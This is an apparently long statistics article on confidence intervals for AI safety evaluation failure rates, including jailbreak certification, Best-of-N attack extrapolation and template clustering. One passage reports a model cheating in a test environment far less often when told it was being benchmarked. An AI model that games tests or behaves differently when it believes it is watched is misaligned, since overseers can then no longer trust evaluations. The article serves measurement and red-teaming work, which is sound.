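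The Wilson interval, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, makes a small change that removes most of this problem. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the measured rate, so a measured rate of zero implies no uncertainty. Wilson's method calculates it from each candidate true rate p instead. It keeps every p that satisfies

|measured rate − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p) / n),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided limit. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. For a true rate of 3% and 100 items, the two-sided Wilson interval has coverage of about 97%, and the exact interval about 99%.

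Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and consider the exact interval needlessly wide. Their Bayesian interval assumes that all true rates are equally likely. Their simulation draws true rates the same way, which guarantees that the Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. They also tried other distributions of true rates, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. For upper limits, the choice between Bayesian and exact hardly matters, because the Bayesian limit under this assumption equals the exact limit with one extra clean item. In the running example, the Bayesian limit is 4.04% and the exact limit is 4.05%.

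For a safety claim, the exact limit's guarantee may be worth a slightly wider interval. If the items are independent, its coverage is never below 95%. After 520 items with no failures, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.52% and the exact limit is 0.57%. If the true rate is 0.55%, a run with no failures happens 5.7% of the time, and the Wilson limit is then too low. That is only slightly more than the 5% allowed, but it occurs when a test finds no failures, which is often when developers most want to quote a limit.

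### Intervals from betting

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a newer family of intervals, based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true failure rate. To test whether the rate could be m or higher, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each item passing, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly m. If the rate is m or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 5%. The tester rejects every m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The upper limit of the interval is the boundary between the rejected values and those that remain.

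The interval depends on how much the gambler stakes. A gambler who stakes everything on each item multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) with every pass and loses it all at the first failure. After n passes and no failures, the gambler has (1 − m)^(−n) dollars. This reaches 20 when m is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the exact limit. With 30 failures in 1,000 items, this gambler would be bankrupt, so a smaller stake is better in that case.

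Suppose m is 4.51% and the gambler's stake leaves 66.5% of the money after a failure and adds 1.58% after a pass. Over 30 failures and 970 passes, $1 grows to about $20, so 4.51% is again the relative-entropy limit. In general, this limit for pass/fail verdicts corresponds to a stake fixed in advance for each m.

The gambler may change the stake from item to item, provided each stake depends only on earlier results. This lets the method adapt to the variance without the correction term of the empirical Bernstein bound, which makes it attractive for graded scores. Because Ville's inequality covers the gambler's whole history, the tester can also check the limit after every item and stop early without losing coverage. For an ordinary pass/fail test of fixed size, the tester has little reason to prefer this method to the exact interval.

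### Which intervals do safety certifications use?

Several research groups have published methods for certifying a language model's failure rate, and most of them use the exact interval. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify the risk that a multi-turn conversation will lead a model to reveal dangerous information. They define a probability distribution over sequences of questions, draw 50 sequences from it, and have GPT-4o judge the responses. The sequences are independent by design because a computer draws them, and the certified rate applies to a precisely defined population.

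With so few samples, the choice of interval matters a good deal. For Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime questions, some with jailbreak prompts, the median 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, which corresponds to no failures in 50 samples. McDiarmid's formula would raise the upper limit to 19.2%. For DeepSeek-R1 on the same test, the exact method gives a median lower limit of 72%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50. McDiarmid's lower limit would be about 66%, so the two methods differ less when failures are common.

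*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the one-sided exact limit for a model that screens out attacks. Here a failure is an attack that the model misses, so n is the number of malicious examples. A dataset of 1,000 examples, of which 100 are malicious, therefore gives the precision of a 100-item test.

Nazeri and colleagues apply the exact interval to repeated responses to a single prompt. They point out that when harmful responses are very rare, the lower limit is usually zero, even though the true probability almost never is. To get a better lower limit, they search for harmful responses deliberately and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however biased the search, so this lower limit is certain, rather than holding with 95% confidence. It can't provide an upper limit, because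 the search may have missed some harmful responses.

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang and colleagues score each response by the probability of harm that a guardrail model assigns to it. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so there is no count of failures for the exact interval to use. Their certificate instead uses the smaller of two upper limits. One is the relative-entropy limit, and the other, from Bentkus's 2004 paper, multiplies a binomial probability by e, about 2.72, to cover graded scores. In the running example, Bentkus's limit is 4.34% and the relative-entropy limit is 4.51%. For 520 items with no failures, the relative-entropy limit is lower, at 0.57% compared with 0.77%.

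None of these certificates uses McDiarmid's inequality. The same half-width appears in other AI testing, usually under Hoeffding's name. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) uses it for the rate of agreement on a bank of test questions, assuming the questions are independent draws and the judging procedure is either fixed or part of the random draw. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) starts from McDiarmid's inequality, but applies it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and adds a term for dependence between questions.

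McDiarmid's inequality has a longer history in certifying engineered systems, where the quantity of interest is seldom a simple average. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (2013) examines proposals to use it for setting safety margins, and warns that it does not help when a system has few inputs and the permitted chance of failure is very small, because the bound can then be wider than the range of the system's output. For n inputs with equal influence on an output between 0 and 1, this happens when n is less than half of ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted chance of failure. If ε is one in a million, it happens with six or fewer inputs.

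## When does the general inequality help with scores that are not plain averages?

Evaluators also report weighted averages, differences between models and worst-case figures, most of which the binomial distribution doesn't describe directly. McDiarmid's inequality covers any score whose bounded-difference constants we can work out. It is most useful when each input has only a small effect on the score and the evaluator wants to know the expected score. Many common scores don't meet both conditions, or have a simpler, narrower interval.

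### Reweighted averages

In an average reweighted by category, the constant for each item in category k is the item's weight in the average, c_i = w_k/n_k, where w_k is the category's weight and n_k is its number of items. Together, the items in the category add w_k²/n_k to Σc_i².

In the running example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 items come from a category that makes up 90% of real use, and the other 900 cover the remaining 10%. Then Σc_i² is 0.9²/100 + 0.1²/900, or about 0.0081, and the half-width is 12.2 percentage points instead of 4.3. If the tester had drawn 900 items from the common category and 100 from the rest, every c_i would be 0.001 and the half-width would be 4.3 points.

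The effective number of units summarizes how evenly the items influence the score:

n_eff = (Σc_i)² / Σc_i².

Here the constants add up to 1, so n_eff is 1/0.0081, or about 123. The 95% half-width is 1.36/√n_eff, so these 1,000 items give the same bound as about 123 equally weighted ones.

The weighted score is not a simple count of failures, so the tester can't compute one exact interval for it, but can compute an exact upper limit for each category and add the limits up with the same weights. Suppose the categories have 3 failures in 100 items and 27 in 900, a measured rate of 3% in both. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the limits are 8.5% and 4.3%, and the weighted upper limit is 8.1%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one category's limit is wrong is at most the sum of the two chances, 5%, so the weighted limit also has at most a 5% chance of error. McDiarmid's inequality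 gives an upper limit of 14.0%.

### Differences between two models

For the difference between two models' failure rates on the same n items, c_i is 2/n, and the two-sided interval with 1,000 items has a half-width of 8.6 percentage points.

If each model had its own 1,000 items, there would be 2,000 inputs with constants of 1/1,000, and the half-width would be 6.1 points. McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives a wider interval when the models share items, even though sharing usually makes a comparison more precise. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same items. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends paired comparisons wherever practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same recommendation and points out that the paired variance could fall to zero if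 the two models' scores were perfectly correlated. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't account for the covariance because it depends only on the largest change each input could cause.

Suppose an old version of a model fails 40 of 1,000 items and a new version fails 30, with 20 failures in common. The failure rates differ by one percentage point. Under the normal approximation, the confidence interval for this difference has a half-width of 1.1 points if we use the pairing and 1.6 if we ignore it.

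For pass/fail verdicts, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* also uses an exact test that ignores items on which the two versions agree. If the new version is no better than the old one, it does better on each remaining item with probability at most 1/2. In the example, the new version does better on 20 of the 30 items where the versions disagree. The chance of 20 or more heads in 30 fair coin flips is 4.9%, low enough to support an improvement at the 5% level. McDiarmid's inequality could not support one here, because it would require at least 78 fewer failures and the old version had only 40.

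### Any failure in several attempts

People who want harmful output from a model can ask repeatedly, so some evaluations count a prompt as failed if any of k responses to it fails. It is then natural to treat a prompt and all its responses as one random input. With 100 prompts and ten responses each, c_i is 1/100 and the half-width is 13.6 points.

Treating the 1,000 responses as separate inputs makes the interval wider, even if the prompts are fixed and the responses are independent. Changing one response can change whether its prompt counts as failed, so each of the 1,000 constants would be 1/100, and the half-width would be 43 points.

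The 30 failures in the running example could come from three prompts that fail every time or from 30 prompts that each fail once. The share of prompts that fail at least once is 3% in the first case and 30% in the second. Because this share is a simple proportion of independent prompts, it has an exact interval, which runs from 0.6% to 8.5% in the first case and from 21% to 40% in the second.

Neither method covers more attempts than the tester ran. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will miss it 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. Extrapolation requires an assumption about how failure probabilities vary between prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that they follow a beta distribution, a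 flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The share of prompts that survive N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero. If r_n is the share of prompts that fail within n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

r_N = 1 − (1 − r_n)(n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of prompts fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 76% will fail within 1,000 attempts. If α is 0.3, it predicts 70%.

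Feng and colleagues tested this method, which they call SABER, on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the failure rate after 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 points. The simple alternative assumes each request's true failure rate equals its observed rate, so it predicts that a request with no failures so far will never fail. Its mean error was 12.04 points. Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval for their prediction, but it accounts only for uncertainty in α. It treats the measured r_n as exact and doesn't cover the possibility that the beta distribution is the wrong shape.

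### Rates that leave some items out

An evaluator may want the failure rate among the requests a model attempted rather than refused. The number of attempted requests is then random, and in the worst case it is one. If that single attempt is a pass, replacing it with a failure moves the rate from 0% to 100%. Every c_i is therefore 1, and McDiarmid's bound is vacuous, even if the model attempted hundreds of requests. Correcting a measured rate for the grader's errors also enlarges the constants, though less drastically.

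The exact interval works here too. If the items are independent draws from one distribution, the number of failures among the attempted items is binomial once we know how many the model attempted. With 30 failures in 600 attempted items, the failure rate is 5% and the exact interval runs from 3.4% to 7.1%.

### Scores built from absolute gaps

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) uses a score that suits McDiarmid's inequality better. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that identifies text as machine-written, and an unbiased one should leave the distribution of the model's outputs unchanged. The score uses m texts from each of three sources for each of n prompts. For each prompt, it takes the absolute difference between the mean results of the first and second sources, then averages these differences over the prompts. It then subtracts the same average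 for the first and third sources.

If each text's result lies between −A and A, replacing one text changes its source's mean for that prompt by at most 2A/m, and the average gap by at most 2A/(mn). Texts from the first source appear in both gaps, so their constant is 4A/(mn). Adding the squares over all 3mn texts gives

Σc_i² = mn × (16 + 4 + 4) × A²/(mn)² = 24A²/(mn).

With 100 prompts, ten texts per source for each prompt and A = 1, the half-width is 0.21 on a scale from −2 to 2. The absolute values rule out a binomial interval, but McDiarmid's inequality requires only that the texts be independent.

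We still need to check what the expected score represents. The absolute gap between two noisy averages is positive on average, even if both sources have the same distribution. This score subtracts one such gap from another, so its expected value is zero when all three sources have the same distribution, because the two gaps then have the same expected value.

### The worst of ten categories

The highest failure rate among several categories has a similar bias, and no subtraction removes it. Suppose an evaluation has ten categories of 100 items each and reports the worst category's rate. Replacing one item changes its category's rate by at most 0.01, so the highest rate also changes by at most 0.01. All 1,000 constants are therefore 0.01, Σc_i² is 0.1, and the interval's half-width is 43 percentage points.

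Another problem is that the interval covers the expected value of the highest measured rate, not the highest true rate. If the true rate is 3% in every category, the highest measured rate is 5.8% on average, because the maximum comes from whichever category had the highest rate by chance.

It is better to compute an interval for each category and use the union bound. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the formula for K conditions estimated at once. For rates between 0 and 1 it is

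half-width = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of items in the smallest category. With K = 10, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, each half-width is 17 points. With 95% confidence, all ten intervals contain their true rates, so the highest true rate is also within 17 points of the highest measured one. The number of categories enters only through a logarithm, so checking ten at once widens each interval by only about a quarter.

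Exact intervals lower the upper limit further. Suppose the worst category has 6 failures in 100 items. If we allow each category a 0.5% chance of error, the exact upper limit for the highest true rate is 14.9%. McDiarmid's inequality gives 44.7%, and that limit is for the expected value of the highest observed rate.

### Certifying physical systems

Engineers have used McDiarmid's inequality to show that a physical system is safe without testing it thousands of times. Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008) proposed it as a certification rule in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*. In their rule, the score is the system's performance on a single occasion, such as the size of the hole a projectile makes in a plate. The inputs are physical quantities such as the projectile's speed and the plate's thickness.

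The system fails if its performance falls to a threshold a or below. The margin M is the expected performance minus a. The uncertainty U, also called the diameter, is √Σc_i². McDiarmid's inequality then gives

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2M²/U²),

so a failure probability of at most ε is guaranteed if M/U is at least √(ln(1/ε)/2). This ratio, the confidence factor, must be at least 1.86 for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 2.63 for one in a million.

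The method appeals to engineers because they need to know only the range of each input, not how likely the values within it are. *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty* (2021) stresses this advantage in applying the method to models that link several scales of a material. The constants are harder to find than in an AI evaluation, where they follow from the scoring formula. Engineers usually search a computer model for the pair of values of each input that changes the output most. McKerns, Strand and colleagues (2012) note in *Building a Framework for Predictive Science* that a search with 10,000 runs takes about a week at one minute per run. Engineers must then add a second diameter for the difference between the model and the real system, which they estimate from physical tests. Scovel and Steinwart (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*,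 point out that good values for these diameters may not be available, and develop tests that estimate them from data.

Lucas and colleagues justified using a model by calculating how many physical tests certification would otherwise take. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they calculated 23,025 tests for a failure probability of 1% and about 3.45 million for 0.1%, with the permitted chance of a wrong certificate set equal to the failure probability. The exact method requires far fewer tests, 459 and 6,905, if none fail. Lucas and colleagues rejected a sharper inequality because it depends on the unknown failure probability, but the exact limit can be calculated without knowing that probability. Their argument for using a model still holds, since 6,905 tests would be too many for most expensive systems.

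They tried the method on a simulated ring that crumples as it implodes. They divided the ring into segments with uncertain stiffness and found that the McDiarmid diameter shrank roughly in proportion to the number of segments raised to the power −0.4, compared with −0.5 for a plain average. The required margin therefore fell as the number of random inputs grew, and they concluded that the method works best for systems with many inputs.

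Many of the later applications had few inputs. *Rigorous model-based uncertainty quantification with application to terminal ballistics, part I* (2011) certified that steel balls would perforate aluminum plates over a range of speeds and plate thicknesses. The confidence factor was 2.93, and estimating the model's error took 40 tests. *Rigorous model-based uncertainty quantification with application to terminal ballistics* (2011), the second part, extended the method to a gas gun whose speed the experimenters could measure but not precisely control. Sun (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys*, used the constants of ten uncertain properties of a magnesium plate to rank their importance.

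### When the trivial bound is better

Timothy Wallstrom of Los Alamos National Laboratory compared McDiarmid's bound with a simpler one in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*. If the expected output is midway between the lowest and highest possible outputs, the output can't differ from it by more than half the range. This bound holds with certainty, so McDiarmid's is useful only if it is smaller.

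To compare them, start with the inputs that give the lowest output and change them one at a time to those that give the highest. Each step raises the output by at most c_i, so the whole range is at most Σc_i. It follows that McDiarmid's bound on a one-sided deviation is at least

range × √(ln(1/ε) / (2n_eff)).

This bound is below half the range only if n_eff exceeds 2 ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.005, which allows a 1% chance of error over both sides, n_eff must exceed 10.6. For the bound to fall below a tenth of the range, n_eff must exceed 265. In the computational examples Wallstrom had considered, n_eff was often only three or four. If a single input accounts for half of Σc_i, n_eff is below four however many other inputs there are.

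In the aluminum plate example, there are only two inputs, so the range of the output is at most √2 times the diameter. A margin of 2.93 diameters is at least twice that range, so failure is impossible under the same assumptions, but McDiarmid's inequality only bounds the probability of failure at one in 28 million.

Wallstrom's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because Σc_i can be much larger than the range. His example is the product of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. The product also lies between 0 and 1, but every c_i is 1, so Σc_i is n. The worst-category score has the same problem. Its n_eff is 1,000, but Σc_i is 10 for a score that can't exceed 1, so the half-width is ten times that of a plain average.

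For a failure rate with weights that add up to 1, a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Its half-width is below 50 percentage points only if the effective sample size, n_eff, exceeds 2 ln 40, or about 7.4. A half-width of 10 points requires an n_eff of about 185. An evaluation with thousands of verdicts can fall short of both values if its only independent units are a handful of templates.

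### The best bound under the same assumptions

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) replaces McDiarmid's formula with a direct search for the highest failure probability among all systems and input distributions that fit the known facts. By definition, no valid bound based on the same facts can be lower.

For example, suppose a score depends on one input, has an expected value of zero and can vary by at most D. We want the highest possible probability p that the score reaches a. The worst case puts probability p at a and the rest as far below as the range allows, at a − D. For the expected value to be zero, p must be 1 − a/D. If a is half of D, the best possible bound is 50%, while McDiarmid's is 61%. If a equals D, the best possible bound is zero, while McDiarmid's is 14%.

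With more inputs, the search seems to cover infinitely many distributions. Owhadi and colleagues proved that, under McDiarmid's assumptions, it is enough to consider distributions in which each input takes at most two values. For two inputs with constants D_1 and D_2, this gives a simple formula,

p = (D_1 + D_2 − a)² / (4D_1D_2),

as long as a lies between the difference of the two constants and their sum.

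The paper's main example is a steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means the ball doesn't perforate the plate. The expected hole area is at least 5.5 mm². The constants are 8.86 mm² for the plate's thickness, 7.20 mm² for the ball's speed and 4.17 mm² for the angle of impact, so n_eff is only about 2.8. The upper bound on the failure probability depends on the method and on what the engineers know.

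| Method | What it uses | Upper bound on failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McDiarmid | Expected area, independence and the three constants | 66.4% |
| Best possible bound | The same facts | 43.7% |
| Best possible bound | Expected area, independence, input ranges and the full formula for the hole's area | 37.9% |

The best possible bound doesn't depend on the angle of impact. The two-input formula, using only the constants for thickness and speed, already gives (8.86 + 7.20 − 5.5)² / (4 × 8.86 × 7.20), or 43.7%. Controlling the angle perfectly would reduce McDiarmid's bound to 62.9% but leave the best possible bound unchanged. An engineer who relied on McDiarmid's formula might therefore spend money on controlling the angle without improving the best bound the evidence supports.

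The 37.9% comes from a numerical search rather than a closed formula. In the worst case found, 37.9% of plates have the maximum thickness and the rest have the minimum, while the ball always travels at the threshold speed for perforating the thickest plates. This suggests the engineers should control the thickness more tightly.

Owhadi and colleagues also compute the lowest failure probability consistent with the facts. If the highest is within the permitted level, the system is certified safe, and if the lowest is above that level, it is certified unsafe. Otherwise the engineers need more information to decide. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, Jin and Sun (2025) add information about averages within separate parts of each input's range, which generally narrows the gap between the two bounds. They still assume the inputs are independent.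 For very rare failures, they consider the method useful mainly for its upper bound.

This kind of search would do little for a plain failure rate. A thousand verdicts that each have a 1/2 probability of being a failure satisfy all of McDiarmid's assumptions, and their average differs from its expected value by 3.1 points or more about 5% of the time. So no bound that uses only those assumptions can reduce the half-width from 4.3 points to less than about 3.1. The exact interval is narrower because it also uses the fact that the number of failures is binomial and was low.

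## What happens when several items share a prompt or a template?

Safety testers often collect several responses to one prompt, reword one request in several ways, or put fifty requests into the same fictional scenario. Items with a common source tend to pass or fail together because the shared text affects how the model treats all of them.

A single line in a prompt can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a tentative experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts the model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). If a tester built fifty items on one version of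 this prompt, including or omitting that line would affect all fifty verdicts.

### Making the cluster the independent unit

McDiarmid's inequality requires independent inputs, but a single input can contain many random quantities. We can therefore treat everything random about a cluster as one input: the template, the requests that fill it, the model's responses and any noise in the grading. If the tester draws the templates independently, these inputs are independent, however strongly the verdicts within each cluster depend on one another.

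Replacing the whole of cluster j can change all n_j of its verdicts, so c_j is n_j/n, the cluster's share of the verdicts. The effective number of units is then

n_eff = n² / Σn_j².

With k clusters of equal size, n_eff is k and the 95% half-width is 1.36/√k, regardless of how many items each cluster contains. The table applies this to the running example and includes one-sided 95% upper limits from the relative-entropy method, which still works because each cluster's failure rate is between 0 and 1.

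| Source of the 1,000 verdicts | n_eff | McDiarmid half-width | Upper limit, 30 failures | Upper limit, no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 separate items | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 prompts, ten responses each | 100 | 13.6 points | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 20 templates, 50 items each | 20 | 30.4 points | 21.8% | 13.9% |

The 13.9% also follows from a direct calculation. If the true rate is p, a randomly drawn template produces at least one failure with probability p or more, since its share of failures can't exceed 1. The chance that none of the 20 templates produces a failure is therefore at most (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. The worst case occurs when a fraction p of the templates make the model fail on every request and the rest never do. In that case, testing fifty items from one template gives no more information than testing one.

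By the same argument, showing that the rate is below 1% without further assumptions requires 299 templates with no failures. Kaur likewise measures a testing budget by the number of approximately independent trials, so 299 items from 20 templates would not be enough.

The choice of unit also matters for the Claude 2 result of four failures among 328 prompts, each with five responses. Kaur's upper limit of 3.09% treats each prompt as a unit. Treating the result as four failures in 1,640 independent responses would give an exact interval of 0.07% to 0.62%, with an upper limit only a fifth as high. The prompt-level limit is also an upper limit on the unreported rate per response, because the share of responses that are harmful can't exceed the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response.

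People can also be clusters. Gray Swan invites the public to try to break models' safeguards in its Arena. It reports 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants, with a success rate of 2.8%. If every message were an independent draw, McDiarmid's half-width would be 0.06 percentage points. With participants as the units, it is at least 2.0 percentage points, and more if some people sent far more messages than others. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, so a different group of volunteers might well have produced a different rate.

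The right unit is the outermost level that the tester samples at random. A developer might make a claim about these 20 templates only, perhaps because its product uses no others. The templates are then fixed and the requests are the random inputs. The half-width is 4.3 points again, provided the tester drew requests separately for each template, but the interval doesn't apply to any other template. If the tester put the same 50 requests into every template, the design would be crossed, and verdicts would also share requests.

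### One dominant template

Unequal clusters make the bound wider. Suppose one template supplies 525 of the 1,000 items and the other 19 supply 25 each. Then Σn_j² is 525² + 19 × 25², or 287,500, so n_eff is only 3.5 and the half-width is 73 points. n_eff is never more than 1/w², where w is the largest cluster's share of the verdicts.

The tester could randomly discard 500 of the dominant template's items, leaving 25 from each template. This narrows the half-width from 73 points to 30 but discards half the data. A less wasteful fix is to keep all the items and average the 20 templates' failure rates with equal weights, which also raises n_eff to 20.

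Equal weights may change the estimated failure rate, though. If 26 of the 30 failures came from the dominant template, that template's failure rate is 5.0%, and the equally weighted average over all the templates is 1.0% instead of 3%. The right figure depends on why the template has so many items. Equal weights are reasonable if the tester simply found it easy to fill. But if it represents half of real use, equal weights understate its importance, and the tester needs more templates of that kind instead.

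De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept an imbalance like this in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark of 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment. A program generated the questions from 118 rules written by engineers. The rules cover 16 types of equipment, but 58% of the questions concern air handling units, and the next largest types, chillers and boilers, have 7% and 6%. De Silva and colleagues kept this mix because it reflects the equipment that technicians deal with. If the goal is to measure performance on that mix, the equipment types are fixed and the rules are the natural units. Someone who wanted to generalize to new types of equipment would have an n_eff below 2.9 and a half-width of at least 80 points.

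### The design effect

The cluster bound allows for all verdicts in a cluster being copies of each other, whereas survey statisticians usually estimate how similar the members of a cluster are.

Suppose each verdict has variance v and any two verdicts from the same cluster have correlation rho, the intraclass correlation. The number of failures in a cluster of m verdicts has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances of rho × v. These add up to mv × (1 + (m − 1) rho). Since the clusters are independent, the measured rate has variance

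(v/n) × (1 + (m − 1) rho).

The second factor is the design effect, which equals 1 when the verdicts are uncorrelated and m when they are copies of one another. If verdicts are independent given their template, rho is the variance of the templates' failure rates divided by v. For example, at a true rate of 3%, a rho of 0.1 means that the templates' failure rates have a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

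For 20 templates with 50 items each and a failure rate of 3%, the normal approximation gives the following half-widths.

| rho | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts | Normal half-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 505 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 7.5 points |

Even a correlation of 0.02, which would be hard to notice in the data, doubles the variance when clusters are this large. With a correlation of 1, the sample is equivalent to 20 independent verdicts, the same as McDiarmid's n_eff. McDiarmid's half-width is then still 4.1 times the normal interval's, as it was for independent items.

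The design effect also helps with planning. If writing a template costs C and running one item costs c, the number of items per template that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

m = √((C/c) × (1 − rho)/rho).

If a template costs $20, an item costs $0.20 and rho is 0.3, the best m is about 15 items per template. Twenty templates with 50 items each cost $600 and are worth 64 independent verdicts, while 26 templates with 15 items each cost $598 and are worth 75. A tester who relies on McDiarmid's bound should write as many templates as the budget allows, with one item each, because extra items from the same template don't narrow the bound.

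### How correlated are real items?

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three capability tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics questions, each translated into several languages. Clustering multiplies McDiarmid's half-width by at least the square root of the average cluster size, and the table compares this minimum with the increase in the standard error that Miller found.

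| Test | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Increase in McDiarmid half-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | at least 4.0 times |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 3.2 times |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | at least 1.8 times |

Squaring Miller's ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. If the clusters within each test were equal in size, rho would be roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The two reading tests have a similar format but very different correlations, so a tester can't safely assume that rho from one benchmark applies to another. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow because they ignore clustering, and recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

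Items that a program generates from a small set of sources can be much more alike. De Silva and colleagues estimate that their 6,690 questions have an effective sample size of about 130, which implies a design effect of about 51. With an average of 57 questions per rule, that corresponds to a rho of about 0.9. Assuming the worst case adds little width here, because clustering by rule makes a normal interval about 7.2 times as wide and McDiarmid's at least 7.5 times as wide. Clustering by rule also changes the conclusions, because the three best models score within one point of each other and tests at the level of rules can't distinguish them.

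None of these four is a safety test. Safety evaluations that put many requests into one jailbreak template resemble DiagnosticIQ more than RACE-H, because the template often determines whether the attack works. This comparison is based on how the evaluations are designed, not on measurements.

### Estimating the correlation from the test itself

A tester doesn't have to know rho in advance. Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect directly from the data. If cluster j has F_j failures in n_j verdicts and r is the measured rate, it is, apart from a negligible correction,

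√(Σ(F_j − n_j r)²) / n.

Each term compares the number of failures in a cluster with the number expected at the overall failure rate. If failures within clusters are unrelated, these differences are small and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If failures tend to occur together within clusters, a few terms are very large and the result is larger than the ordinary standard error.

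The clustered standard error depends on how the 30 failures in the running example are spread over the 20 templates. If five templates have none, five have one, five have two and five have three, it is 0.5 points, about the same as for independent items. If all 30 are in one template, the standard error is 2.9 points. The one-sided upper limits based on these standard errors are 3.8% and 7.8%, while the relative-entropy limit is 21.8% in both cases.

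The worst-case method doesn't use the similarity of the templates in the first case, because 20 similar templates don't rule out a small group of very different ones. Suppose a tenth of the templates in the population make the model fail every time and the rest have a failure rate of 3%, so that the true rate is 12.7%. A tester who samples 20 templates has about a 12% chance of drawing none from the bad tenth. The results then look just like the first case, and the clustered upper limit of about 4% is far too low.

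The cluster bootstrap has the same problem. It draws whole templates at random with replacement from the observed ones, recomputes the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed rates form the interval. Resampling whole templates keeps related verdicts together, but it can't produce a template that the tester never drew.

Suppose 5% of templates make the model fail 60% of the time and the rest never do, so the true failure rate is 3%. A random sample of 20 templates has a 36% chance of including none of the bad ones. The measured rate is then zero, and both methods give an interval of zero width. The clustered normal interval contains the true rate in almost all the other cases, so its coverage is about 64%. Replacing the normal multiplier of 1.96 with 2.09, the usual correction for 20 clusters, doesn't help when the standard error is zero. With 100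 templates, the chance of missing the bad ones falls to 0.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated clusters with a wide range of correlations. Each simulated model had an overall accuracy, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its accuracy on each cluster varied around this figure. A second random number, d, set how much it varied, with the correlation rho equal to 1/(1 + d). The distribution they chose for d makes rho about 0.6 on average. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal intervals had correct coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had correct coverage at every sample size tested, from 3 to 100 questions.

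The Bayesian method draws many pairs of overall accuracy and d from their assumed distributions and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed results. The interval comes from the weighted accuracies. As with independent items, the simulation favoured this method because the simulated data came from the distributions that the method assumed. When a safety tester observes no failures, the results contain little information about rho, so the interval depends heavily on what the tester assumed about d.

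Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for clustered data of this kind. However, the relative-entropy upper limit, with clusters as units, guarantees coverage for any number of independent clusters of equal size. With 20 templates, this limit can't be lower than 13.9%.

### Can a variance-based bound do better?

The empirical Bernstein bound doesn't help with 20 clusters, because its correction for not knowing the variance is 45 percentage points. Even if no item fails, its upper limit is 45%, compared with 27% from McDiarmid's inequality and 13.9% from the relative-entropy bound. With fewer than 52 clusters, the correction alone exceeds McDiarmid's one-sided margin.

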